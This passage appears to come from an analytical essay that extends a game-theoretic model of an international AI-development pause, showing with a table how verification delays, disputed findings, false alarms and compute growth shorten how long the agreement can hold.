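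Some factors that Gan leaves out would help an agreement last longer. Governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it. They could also limit the growth of computing power, which has one of the largest effects on how long the agreement can hold. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9. Slower growth should therefore extend it, though this would hurt commercial customers. The general result that the window shrinks as computing power grows is much less sensitive to all these changes than the estimate of any particular month.

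### When the evidence is ambiguous

The model's least realistic assumption for dual-use computing is that every finding is true and public, so when A finds a secret program, everyone accepts the finding and A restarts. In practice, B would say that a pharmaceutical customer was using the chips, and A might spend months checking that claim.

Gan calculates the effect of a delay before A can restart but doesn't model such disputes. A dispute that delayed A's response would use up the window in the same way. The first three rows below are Gan's, and the last two extend them using Gan's catch-up times.

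| Delay between finding and response | Last month at the baseline monitoring cost | Last month at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 month | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| 2 months | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| 3 months | About 7 | About 21 |
| 6 months | Never | About 9 |

At the baseline cost, a delay of just over five months rules out the agreement from the start. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years, and the one over the size of Soviet nuclear tests lasted longer.

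B may also get some findings dismissed altogether. If B can explain away half of them, A needs twice as many findings for the same effect. That is equivalent to doubling the cost of monitoring, which makes the agreement impossible at any date.

False alarms would also make cheating harder to deter. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a false alarm ends the pause even though B is complying. Compliance is then worth 2.2 to B instead of 2.5, and the chance of an alarm if B cheats has to rise from 32 to 45 percent to deter B from cheating. At the baseline cost, the countries would not pay for that much monitoring even in the first month. A therefore can't solve the problem of slow investigations just by acting on every suspicion.

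A fixed deadline for investigations would also become too late as the pause went on. In Gan's example, a violation begins in month 12 and is discovered ten months later. That would have been soon enough at the start of the pause, when B needed 12 months to catch up, but by month 12 B needs only 8.61 months. An agreement could shorten its deadlines on a published schedule as computing power grows.

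It could also require B to switch off the suspect chips until the investigation ends, so that the dispute no longer uses up the window. If the chips were in a single data center, a compliant B would lose 0.5 percent of its computing power during the investigation, which it might accept if A had to compensate it for false alarms. The shutdown wouldn't stop B from using a copy of the checkpoint at a site that A hasn't found.
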